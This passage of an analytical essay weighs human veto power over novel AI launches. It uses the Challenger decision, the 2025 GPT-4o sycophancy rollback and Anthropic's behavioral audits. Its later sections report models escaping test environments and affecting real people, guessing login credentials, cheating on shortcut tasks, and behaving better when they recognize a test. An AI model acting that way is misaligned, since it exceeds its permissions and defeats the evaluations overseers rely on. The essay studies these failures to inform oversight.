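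The benefit of human review also depends on people making different mistakes from the AI. Automation bias can undo this benefit if the reviewer reads the AI's verdict first. People also make the same mistakes as each other. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people provides the equivalent of four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison may be too favorable to people, because the test counted the majority human answer as correct and so could not detect mistakes that most people made.

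A different kind of machine might provide some of the same protection, though early evidence is not encouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. The comparison covered only two decision models, so it cannot establish how decision models behave in general.

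### Losses that nobody can undo

Human review takes time and can delay a useful product, so it has to be worth its cost. In the simplest calculation, a review is worth its cost c when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the launch would cause severe harm, d is the chance that the review would find the problem in time, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the review costs 1 unit, the loss would be 1,000 units, the chance of severe harm is 0.5% and the review would catch the problem 40% of the time. Then the review prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 2 units, twice what it costs.

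The size of the loss depends heavily on whether the company can reverse it. If the company could withdraw the product after the first complaints and repair most of the damage, the loss might be only 50 units. The same review would then be worth 0.1 units, and launching without it would make sense. The argument therefore does not extend to most routine updates.

Withdrawing a product does not always undo its harm. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe a man with cognitive difficulties who exchanged romantic messages with "Big Sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman and proposed a meeting in New York. He died after a fall on his way there. Meta could still change the chatbot after his death, but some releases are themselves permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot recover the copies that people have downloaded.

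The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the review would also stop 5% of harmless launches, with a loss of 20 units each, these mistakes would lose about 1 unit per launch on average, and the review would only just break even. A human veto is worth having if reviewers find real problems without stopping too many good products, which depends partly on how accurately people judge new cases.

For a first-of-kind deployment, the bigger difficulty is that nobody can estimate p reliably. If the review in the example raises no false alarms, it breaks even when p is 0.25%. If informed estimates of p range from 0.01% to 2%, the review is worth between 0.04 and 8 units, so the calculation cannot show whether to hold it. Experience will not resolve this soon, because by the rule of three a company would need about 1,200 similar launches without severe harm to show that p is below 0.25%.

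In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later, waiting has value in itself. Their example was a natural area that a developer could build on now or later but could not restore. Similarly, a company that holds back a model's weights for three months can still publish them afterward, but it cannot take them back once they are public.

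Critics can answer that delay also causes permanent losses, such as when patients die while a useful medical tool waits for approval. If L is large enough, the formula also appears to justify endless reviews. In practice, each new review is likely to find fewer of the remaining problems, so d falls and further reviews eventually aren't worthwhile. But the formula gives no reason to prefer a human reviewer over a machine with the same d and a lower cost.

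### How much risk to accept, and for whom

Suppose one version of a health chatbot would give a million people slightly better advice and seriously harm ten others. A more restricted version would help 700,000 and harm two. Even a perfect forecast would provide only these figures, and someone would still have to decide whether small benefits to 300,000 more people justify serious harm to eight more. It may also matter whether those eight are adults who understood the risk or children who did not.

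The philosopher Richard Rudner made a related argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence for the claim that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

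The rule of three requires a choice of confidence level, and no further test can determine which level is right. At 95% confidence, 4,100 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 730 in a million. A company that insists on 99% confidence has to replace the 3 in the formula with 4.6, and the same data then give a limit of about 1,120 in a million.

Companies also choose which harms to count. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji criticize Meta's policy on high-risk AI because it covers biological weapons and attacks on protected corporate systems but leaves out harm to children and to users' health. A product could meet every requirement in such a policy and still be unacceptable to people with different priorities.

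People can make some of these decisions in advance. When they set a capability threshold, they judge how much risk is acceptable, and software can then apply the threshold. This works well when the people who set it had similar products in mind. But they may never have considered the trade-off that a first-of-kind product presents, in which case someone has to make that choice for the first time. The company's executives are not necessarily the right people to make it on behalf of everyone who bears the risk.

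### Someone to answer for the launch

When an automated review clears a harmful product, it can be hard to say who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to hold them fully responsible, and the machine cannot take responsibility itself.

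Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji reject that excuse for Meta. They argue that corporate leaders remain accountable for an AI reviewer's results, "no matter how advanced" the AI is, because those leaders set the policies it applies. They add that replacing human reviewers conveniently removes employees who might object to a launch or become whistleblowers. This matters in practice because a company that replaces its reviewers with software loses people who could resign over a product or take their concerns to a regulator.

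But accountability alone does not require a person to examine every case. A car company is responsible for faulty brakes even if robots fitted them. Meta's chief executive has to certify a privacy program that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year, and nobody expects him to read them all. Accountability requires an identifiable person to accept responsibility for the launch, which is a weaker requirement than human review.

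A person can fairly accept responsibility for a launch only if they have enough information to understand the risk and enough power to refuse. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A manager who signs hundreds of approvals a week without time to question them would be in that position. For a few consequential launches a year, a company can give the decision-maker the necessary time and authority.

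### Whether an automatic stop would be enough

Missing records, unmeasured harms, shared blind spots and irreversible losses are all reasons for caution, but a company can automate caution too. It could program its release system to hold any launch that is sufficiently unfamiliar, for example because the product has a new kind of user, the model scores higher than any earlier one or the company could not take the release back. The software would not have to determine whether the product was dangerous, and a deadline that might sway a manager would not affect it.

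Only the arguments about values and accountability call for a human decider even where machines predict better. If a forecasting system predicted the harms of new products better than any group of experts, the company would have much less reason to worry about missing records or blind spots, and it would have a usable estimate of p for its calculation. It would still have to decide how much harm was acceptable, and somebody would still have to answer for that decision.

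The two kinds of argument need different replies. Someone who wants human review because tests miss too much should be willing to change position if the tests improve enough. But better tests are no reason to change position for someone who thinks only an accountable person may impose a risk on the public.

Supporters of human review can reply that an automatic stop has the same weakness as the tests it is meant to correct. Somebody has to list in advance the ways a launch can be unfamiliar, and the list can leave something out, just as Meehl's sociologist had no variable for broken legs. Suppose an update to a translation model involves the same users, languages and abilities as the last ten updates, but will go live two days before an election, when millions of people will use it to read voting instructions. The release system clears it as routine because no one thought to put elections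 on the list, but a reviewer notices the timing.

An automatic stop also has to end at some point. The company can release a familiar product once it passes a known test, but a new product may have no suitable test. Somebody then has to decide what the company must learn before it proceeds, or the stop becomes permanent.

In the election example, human review helps only if a person sees the update. If software sends reviewers only the cases it recognizes as unfamiliar, they will miss the ones nobody foresaw. A company can reduce this problem by having people inspect a random sample of routine launches and letting any employee request a review. It can also keep the automatic stop alongside the human veto, so reviewers can add reasons to hold a launch but cannot dismiss the ones already on the list.

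## The case for binding the human decision-makers too

A veto protects the public only if its holder is willing to use it. Supporters of the third position doubt that a company's managers will often be willing to block a launch. A manager may have only an afternoon to judge a launch that took a year to prepare, and may report to the executive who promised it to investors. Supporters would therefore restrict the decision-makers with fixed rules, independent reviewers or approval from outside the company.

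### Commercial pressure

Part of the argument is about who pays when a launch goes wrong. Suppose that launching now, instead of after three more months of work, would earn a company 5 units but carry a 1% chance of harm worth 1,000 units. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost the company a fifth of that harm, and the rest would fall on other people. Leaving aside the benefit to users, the early launch is worth on average

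5 − 0.01 × 200 = +3 units to the company

5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5 units to everyone together

An executive could know all these figures, reason perfectly and still launch. Better tests would not change that decision, because the executive already has the information.

Competition increases the gain from launching early, since customers who leave for a rival may not come back. A team can also be under more pressure to launch early than the company as a whole. If launch speed counts in a team's evaluation, as Krieger said it does at Meta, the team could gain from a launch that the company later regrets.

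The argument is weaker when the company expects to bear most of the harm itself. If it bore three-fifths of the harm in the example, its expected loss would be 6 units and it would wait. Stricter liability could therefore partly replace a rule, provided victims can trace the harm to the launch and the company can afford to pay.

### Human oversight as cover

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that a human check can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines policies that let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person oversees them. He argues that people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so these policies give agencies a false sense of security. Agencies adopt flawed algorithms because they expect a person to correct them, and they can avoid responsibility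 when nobody does.

A launch review could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's tests miss 10% of serious faults, and its policy is not to launch if it expects to miss more than 6%. It adds a human sign-off, assumes this will catch half of the remaining faults, and starts launching with an expected miss rate of 5%. If the managers simply follow the test results, the true rate is still 10%. Without the sign-off, the company would have had to improve its tests before launching.

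Green wrote about government agencies, where staff may use the same algorithm in case after case. A committee that spends weeks on a single launch may do better than those staff, but a company that relies on such a committee should have evidence that it does.

A human sign-off can also shift the blame for a failure onto the person who gave it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, a community of ethnographers. Her examples, given in John Naughton's column *Moral crumple zones*, include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. After that car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged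 the driver but not the company.

Dismissing a rushed reviewer for approving a harmful product is unfair, and it can also prevent the company from learning. The company then has less reason to ask why the product passed its tests or why the reviewer had so little time. Senior executives are less exposed to blame because they control the schedule.

In 2026, financial regulators raised related doubts about relying on a "human in the loop", a person who approves a system's individual decisions. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on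 a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade and make payments, which may act far too often for people to check, a problem that a company making a few major launches a year doesn't have.

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding consultation paper, is more relevant to launches. It describes oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight and investigating those who always approve what the AI recommends. The FSB still lists human approval of every decision as a suitable safeguard in some cases, so it objects only to nominal review. A company can train its reviewers and give them authority, but giving them an incentive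 to stop a product that funds their salaries is much harder.

### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the accident, found that engineers had opposed the launch the evening before and managers had overruled them.

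Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and they had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the first ring sealed too late, gas could get past it, and by then the second might no longer seal either.

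The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and gas had blown past them and left jet-black soot. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by teleconference. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

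Their evidence had gaps. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objections. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. He said a 53°F limit might force NASA to wait until April.

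Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson reviewed the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they realized they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said management had to decide. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. They returned to the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

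Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. When the evidence is inconclusive, a team that has to prove a launch safe will wait, while one that has to prove it dangerous will go ahead. Thiokol could not have proved the danger even in hindsight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints did not fail, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

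The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy did not pass it on because he thought his level of management had resolved it and the launch broke no written criterion.

### What the temperature data showed

The evening before the Challenger launch, the managers compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

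| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission could choose where to divide the flights after seeing the results.

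In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate how the risk of damage changed with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that to about 2%. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, but that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait.

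Challenger supports the case for both formulas and expert judgment, because a simple calculation pointed against launching and Boisjoly reached the same conclusion by looking at soot. Nobody did the full calculation before the launch, so the warning the managers set aside came from people. The third position would take away the managers' freedom to set it aside.

NASA managers had used their freedom to set aside safety restrictions before the Challenger accident. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent further flights until the problem was under control. Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for six launches in a row, and the top shuttle managers knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Days before the accident, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, although engineers were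 still working on it. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had proposed the closure in writing and told the Commission he did so because he was asked to.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) found that managers' supposed safety violations before the Challenger disaster had followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had together come to accept O-ring damage as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Her finding contradicts the usual account, in which managers knew the danger and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan had chosen the case because it looked like typical misconduct, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the records changed her mind.

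The shuttle was a new, reusable design, so everyone expected some damage. Most flights had no trouble with the boosters. When a problem appeared, engineers found a local cause, fixed it and saw the next flights return safely. Each decision to fly then became part of the case for the next one. In 1984, NASA accepted a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches because an O-ring had sealed in tests with 0.095 inches missing. The following year, an O-ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA attributed the loss to its leak-check method and kept flying.

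Vaughan thinks commercial pressure shaped what people regarded as reasonable long before the evening before the launch. NASA had persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle by promising frequent flights with paying customers. Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish the teleconference before midnight, when costly preparations would begin, and their charts contained errors that NASA noticed. All but one left the call expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing because he followed NASA's norms about who could speak.

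If Vaughan is right, punishment would do little to prevent a similar decision, since people don't weigh the penalty for something they consider normal. The executive in the commercial example knows the odds and launches anyway, whereas NASA's managers misjudged them. The Commission similarly found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time", but it also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Under either explanation, replacing these managers with more honest ones might not have stopped the launch.

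### Thresholds fixed in advance

Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if NASA's written criteria had included the 53°F limit. An AI company can decide which test results will block a release before it has a model to sell. It can also apply any change to a threshold only to later models, so a team can't relax the standard for the launch it is working on.

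But rigid rules fail on new cases, as NASA's did. None of its launch criteria covered the temperature of the joints. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster but did not report it, because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

A broader rule could help. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to stay within the range of its experience, which did not require anyone to have foreseen this particular failure. But every new AI model falls outside past experience in some respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Even a numerical limit can be disputed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, objected that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F.

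Automatic limits can also cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some outside experts favored "predefined circuit breakers" for certain risky new uses of AI, while others worried that shutting down a faulty system could interrupt payments across the financial system. Holding back an unreleased product is usually safer than shutting down one that people depend on, but a threshold could still delay an urgent security fix. A company could exempt such fixes in advance, as long as the exemption is narrow.

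### A one-way rule

Under a one-way rule, people may veto a launch but may not waive a warning. Vaughan's work supports this asymmetry. She thinks people who want to launch should have to provide rigorous numbers, but that in unprecedented conditions the observations and intuition of the experts closest to the technology should be enough to stop a launch. By that standard, Boisjoly did not have to quantify his concerns.

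Thiokol had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not launch over its objections. Its managers dropped those objections in half an hour, without running a new test. A one-way rule therefore also has to cover withdrawing a veto, for instance by requiring new evidence and the agreement of the person who cast it.

Critics worry that reviewers have nothing to lose by casting a veto. If a reviewer blocks a harmless product, nobody may find out that it was harmless, but a reviewer who clears a dangerous one could lose their job. Suppose the reviewer would lose 100 units after a disaster and only 0.1 units by casting a veto. The reviewer would then have an incentive to block every launch with more than a 0.1% chance of disaster, however useful the product.

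In practice, objecting is rarely so easy. About ten engineers took part in Thiokol's private discussion, and by Boisjoly's account only he and Thompson kept arguing against their own executives and a major customer. This doesn't establish that people usually object too little, because presidential commissions don't investigate delays to launches that would have been safe. A company can discourage careless vetoes by asking objectors to write down their reasons and what evidence would resolve their concern. It can also record how past vetoes turned out, much as the Financial Stability Board suggests analyzing cases where people override an AI system.

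Under a one-way rule, a faulty test could block every launch. Anthropic treated a worrying score for harmful manipulation as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed to be saturated. A strict one-way rule would have forbidden this and required a better test. Someone outside the launch team would have to approve the new test, because a team that could choose it would regain the power to waive a bad result.

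### Reviewers outside the product team

Mulloy was responsible for the booster project and could also waive the constraint on the boosters. Reviewers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch would have less reason to waive such a constraint. The FSB recommends that staff who took no part in designing or developing an AI system monitor it after deployment.

Independent reviewers, however, usually know less about the product. NASA had internal and external safety panels, and people whose only job in a launch review was to find flaws in other teams' analyses. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on what each team told them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work can hide a problem even if nobody intends to hide it. In early 1985, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings raised concerns about low temperatures.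 By the time it reached NASA's top level of review, it had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

Access to the original data can make up for some of this ignorance. After the accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature and damage across all the launches and found a pattern the specialists had missed, though they had the advantage of knowing that something had gone wrong. An AI company could let its reviewers read full test transcripts and run their own tests, and let any engineer take a concern to them directly.

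### Approval from outside the company

Even independent reviewers work for a company that needs to sell its products. Some supporters therefore want an outside body to approve the most dangerous launches, as some proposed laws would require. Green recommends a similar step for government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, provide evidence that the plan for human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval.

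The objection about knowledge is stronger here, since outsiders may learn about a model mainly from the people who built it. A congressional committee that investigated Challenger concluded that NASA's launch reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw the project's managers had already accepted. An outside approver who merely repeats the company's conclusion would add no protection and would bring back the problem Green describes.

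Outsiders don't need to match the developer's expertise if the developer has to prove its case. In 1986, outsiders could have asked for results from a test of a complete joint at the forecast temperature. Mulloy could cite two tests of an O-ring at 30°F, but neither used a complete joint. An approver who insisted on a complete-joint test would have stopped the launch, even without knowing how the seal would fail.

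The approver also has to be willing to refuse. NASA, a government agency outside Thiokol, had the power to reject Thiokol's recommendation but used its position to press for a launch. A regulator with a mandate to help its country's AI companies beat foreign rivals could face similar pressure.

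## What automated tests have missed

The argument for a human veto depends partly on whether automated analysis tends to fail where a risk is new. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake. Developers and outside testers have since published much more evidence about how tests fail, and some evidence that tests catch problems people would miss.

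### The GPT-4o update

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

One of the changes in an OpenAI model update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favored the kinds of answers users had liked, sometimes because those answers agreed with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

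The company had four kinds of check that might have caught this. Its offline tests, which run before any user sees the model, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a flattering model harms users who have no bad intent. The small group of users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company's own experts also tested the model by hand, and some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

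No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few expert testers were uneasy, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. To limit the damage, staff changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and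 said the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

Commenting on this account in May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B trials overrule the testers. That describes the decision accurately, but the A/B trial recorded human opinions too. A few specialists, who were judging the model's character, disagreed with a larger number of users, who were mostly judging whether they liked its answers. Users can enjoy flattering answers even if getting advice from a model that flatters them is bad for them.

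The trial was also poorly suited to testing this change because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and those ratings had just become part of the training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

### How much one bad launch can prove

The testers deserve credit for noticing something, but the managers could not tell from "slightly off" what to measure, how serious the problem was or what would fix it.

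The case is also famous because it went badly. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt equally uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and the value of their warnings depends on that number. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about 40 of those 50. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the 950 sound updates, they raise 285 false alarms, and 40 of their 325 warnings, or about 12%, are correct. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the sound updates, about 46% of their warnings are correct.

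Even a 12% chance of a serious fault could justify a short delay. The managers could have postponed that Thursday's launch by a few days and asked the testers to work out what bothered them. That might have led to a sycophancy test like the one OpenAI added to its launch process after the rollback.

OpenAI also promised to approve a model's behavior explicitly at every launch, and to treat faults of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It has kept at least the measurable part of its plan, since the GPT-5 system card, published that August, included scores for sycophancy. Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches because its testers are uneasy, since a blocked launch leaves little public trace unless the company announces it. OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks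 in 2026, but it had seen that model fail in specific ways, so the pause doesn't show whether the company would act on unease alone. A company that wanted credit for keeping such a promise could publish how many launches its testers had questioned and what happened to each.

The update had not looked like a new kind of launch. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. However, people's use of the product had changed, and many had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The episode supports the claim that tests miss new risks, but this risk might also have escaped human review if reviewers were sent only novel products.

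### Situations missing from the audit

By September 2026, Anthropic's automated behavioral audit was scoring every transcript for sycophancy and, separately, for encouraging a user's delusions. Once people have identified a fault, software can check for it in thousands of conversations. The audit still depends on which situations those conversations cover, and Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots.

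The audit's scenarios do not follow the pattern of real use, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to a model that it is in a test. Coverage is thin for very long tasks, groups of AI models working together and languages other than English. The audit also does not examine subtle changes in a model's behavior after a user has broken through its safeguards. When a model cannot complete a task within its test environment, it sometimes looks for a way out of that environment, and Anthropic thinks it should test many more situations of this kind.

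Several of these gaps involve the same features that make a deployment first-of-kind. A model that can run a laboratory project for a month is new because of the length of its tasks, and a health chatbot for villages may be new because of its language. The audit's 4,100 sessions provide the least evidence about such products.

Recordings of real work would make tests more realistic, and Anthropic starts some sessions from them. It does so sparingly, partly because a transcript shows how an older model behaved, and a new model might never have reached the same position. A product that nobody has used yet has no recordings.

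Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious failure, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026. The Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had switched on internet access, as it normally did for such tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

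Nine in 43 is about 21%, so this behavior was common in that setting. If each run has a 21% chance of going wrong, the chance that 20 runs all go well is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%. A small number of sessions in that setting would almost certainly have exposed the problem, even though thousands of sessions in other settings might never do so.

A second, milder case occurred while one of Anthropic's partners was testing Fable 5.1. In one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside its test environment that it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model did not hide what it was doing and changed nothing outside the test. The partner searched its older records only after this incident, and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

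Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught these recent incidents and its internal evaluations did not. It has since expanded its audit to measure attempts to escape a test environment. The incidents are strong evidence for having outsiders test a model, but weaker evidence for favoring human judgment over automation, because the outsiders were also running automated tests, though different ones that they had designed.

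An automated test can miss a fault it is able to recognize if the test situations give the model little occasion to commit it. This happened in Anthropic's training runs, where an automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model used, or searched for, login details it should not have had. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full range of environments, some of them too new for earlier models to have trained in. The 0.43% includes attempts that the model abandoned.

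### Checks that models outgrew

A test can also become obsolete without anyone changing it. Anthropic trains its models to operate computers through the screen, and early in the training of Mythos 5.1 its staff found that some of these exercises rewarded bad behavior. The model would reach a login page without having been given login details, and it earned a reward for guessing them.

This habit spread beyond the faulty exercises. Anthropic built a separate test from exercises without the fault and found that all its production models tried to guess login details every time they reached a login page. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use exercises and found that about half either rewarded such shortcuts or made one available. It withdrew those exercises from future training until it could improve them.

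Anthropic had checked the exercises before using them and had tried to break them, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of the shortcuts a stronger model found. It had also improved its checking process without rechecking the exercises that had passed the old one. A clean result therefore applied only to models about as capable as the one used for the check, which is a serious limitation when a launch is meant to release a more capable model.

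People found the original problem by manual review during training. Anthropic says AI classifiers often could not tell whether an action in these complicated exercises counted as cheating. Part of the remedy is still automated. Weaker models find more of the shortcuts when given much more computing time and better instructions, so a company can use them to partly anticipate what its next model will do.

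Tests that track gradual progress may also fail to warn of a breakthrough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that each model does modestly better than the last, and that at some point somebody will work out how to overcome the ways these models fail. He doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect that change in advance. Those methods include exercises with teams of human experts, so adding people to a test does not by itself solve the problem.

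### Tests that models recognize

In March 2026, Anthropic encountered a simple form of evaluation awareness on BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. Correct answers in those cases were not evidence that the model could search well.

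The consequences are harder to interpret in a test of behavior. The audit of Mythos 5.2 reported a figure of 43% for evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. According to the company's definitions, which cheema quotes, a score of 1 means the readings contain no sign that the model was treating the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. The 43% counts only scores of 6 or more, where the readings linked the signs to a concrete choice. The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

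Mythos 5.2 may therefore have recognized more than 43% of the tests. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model hid bad behavior, because the choice in question might have been harmless.

A made-up example shows why cheema wants Anthropic to report how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Suppose an audit finds misbehavior in 3% of sessions, and awareness affected the model's choices in 43%. If awareness suppressed all misbehavior in those sessions, and they were otherwise like the rest, the 3% came entirely from the other 57%, and the rate without awareness would be 3/0.57, or about 5.3%. If the affected sessions were instead the most tempting ones, the model might have misbehaved in all of them without awareness, and the rate would be 46%. If awareness caused all the misbehavior that the audit found, the rate without it would be zero. Knowing only that awareness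 affected 43% of sessions doesn't narrow this range.

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. When Anthropic weakened the internal signal that an earlier Claude model used to recognize tests, misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, had found no egregious misalignment in the same model, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider its results much evidence either way. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* also describes covert harmful behavior increasing when test awareness is removed and decreasing when it is added.

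*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest effect, from a small test. Models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, changed one line in one task and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a company that compared the two models using an obvious test would greatly overestimate how much the newer one had improved.

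OpenAI has found the opposite pattern. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

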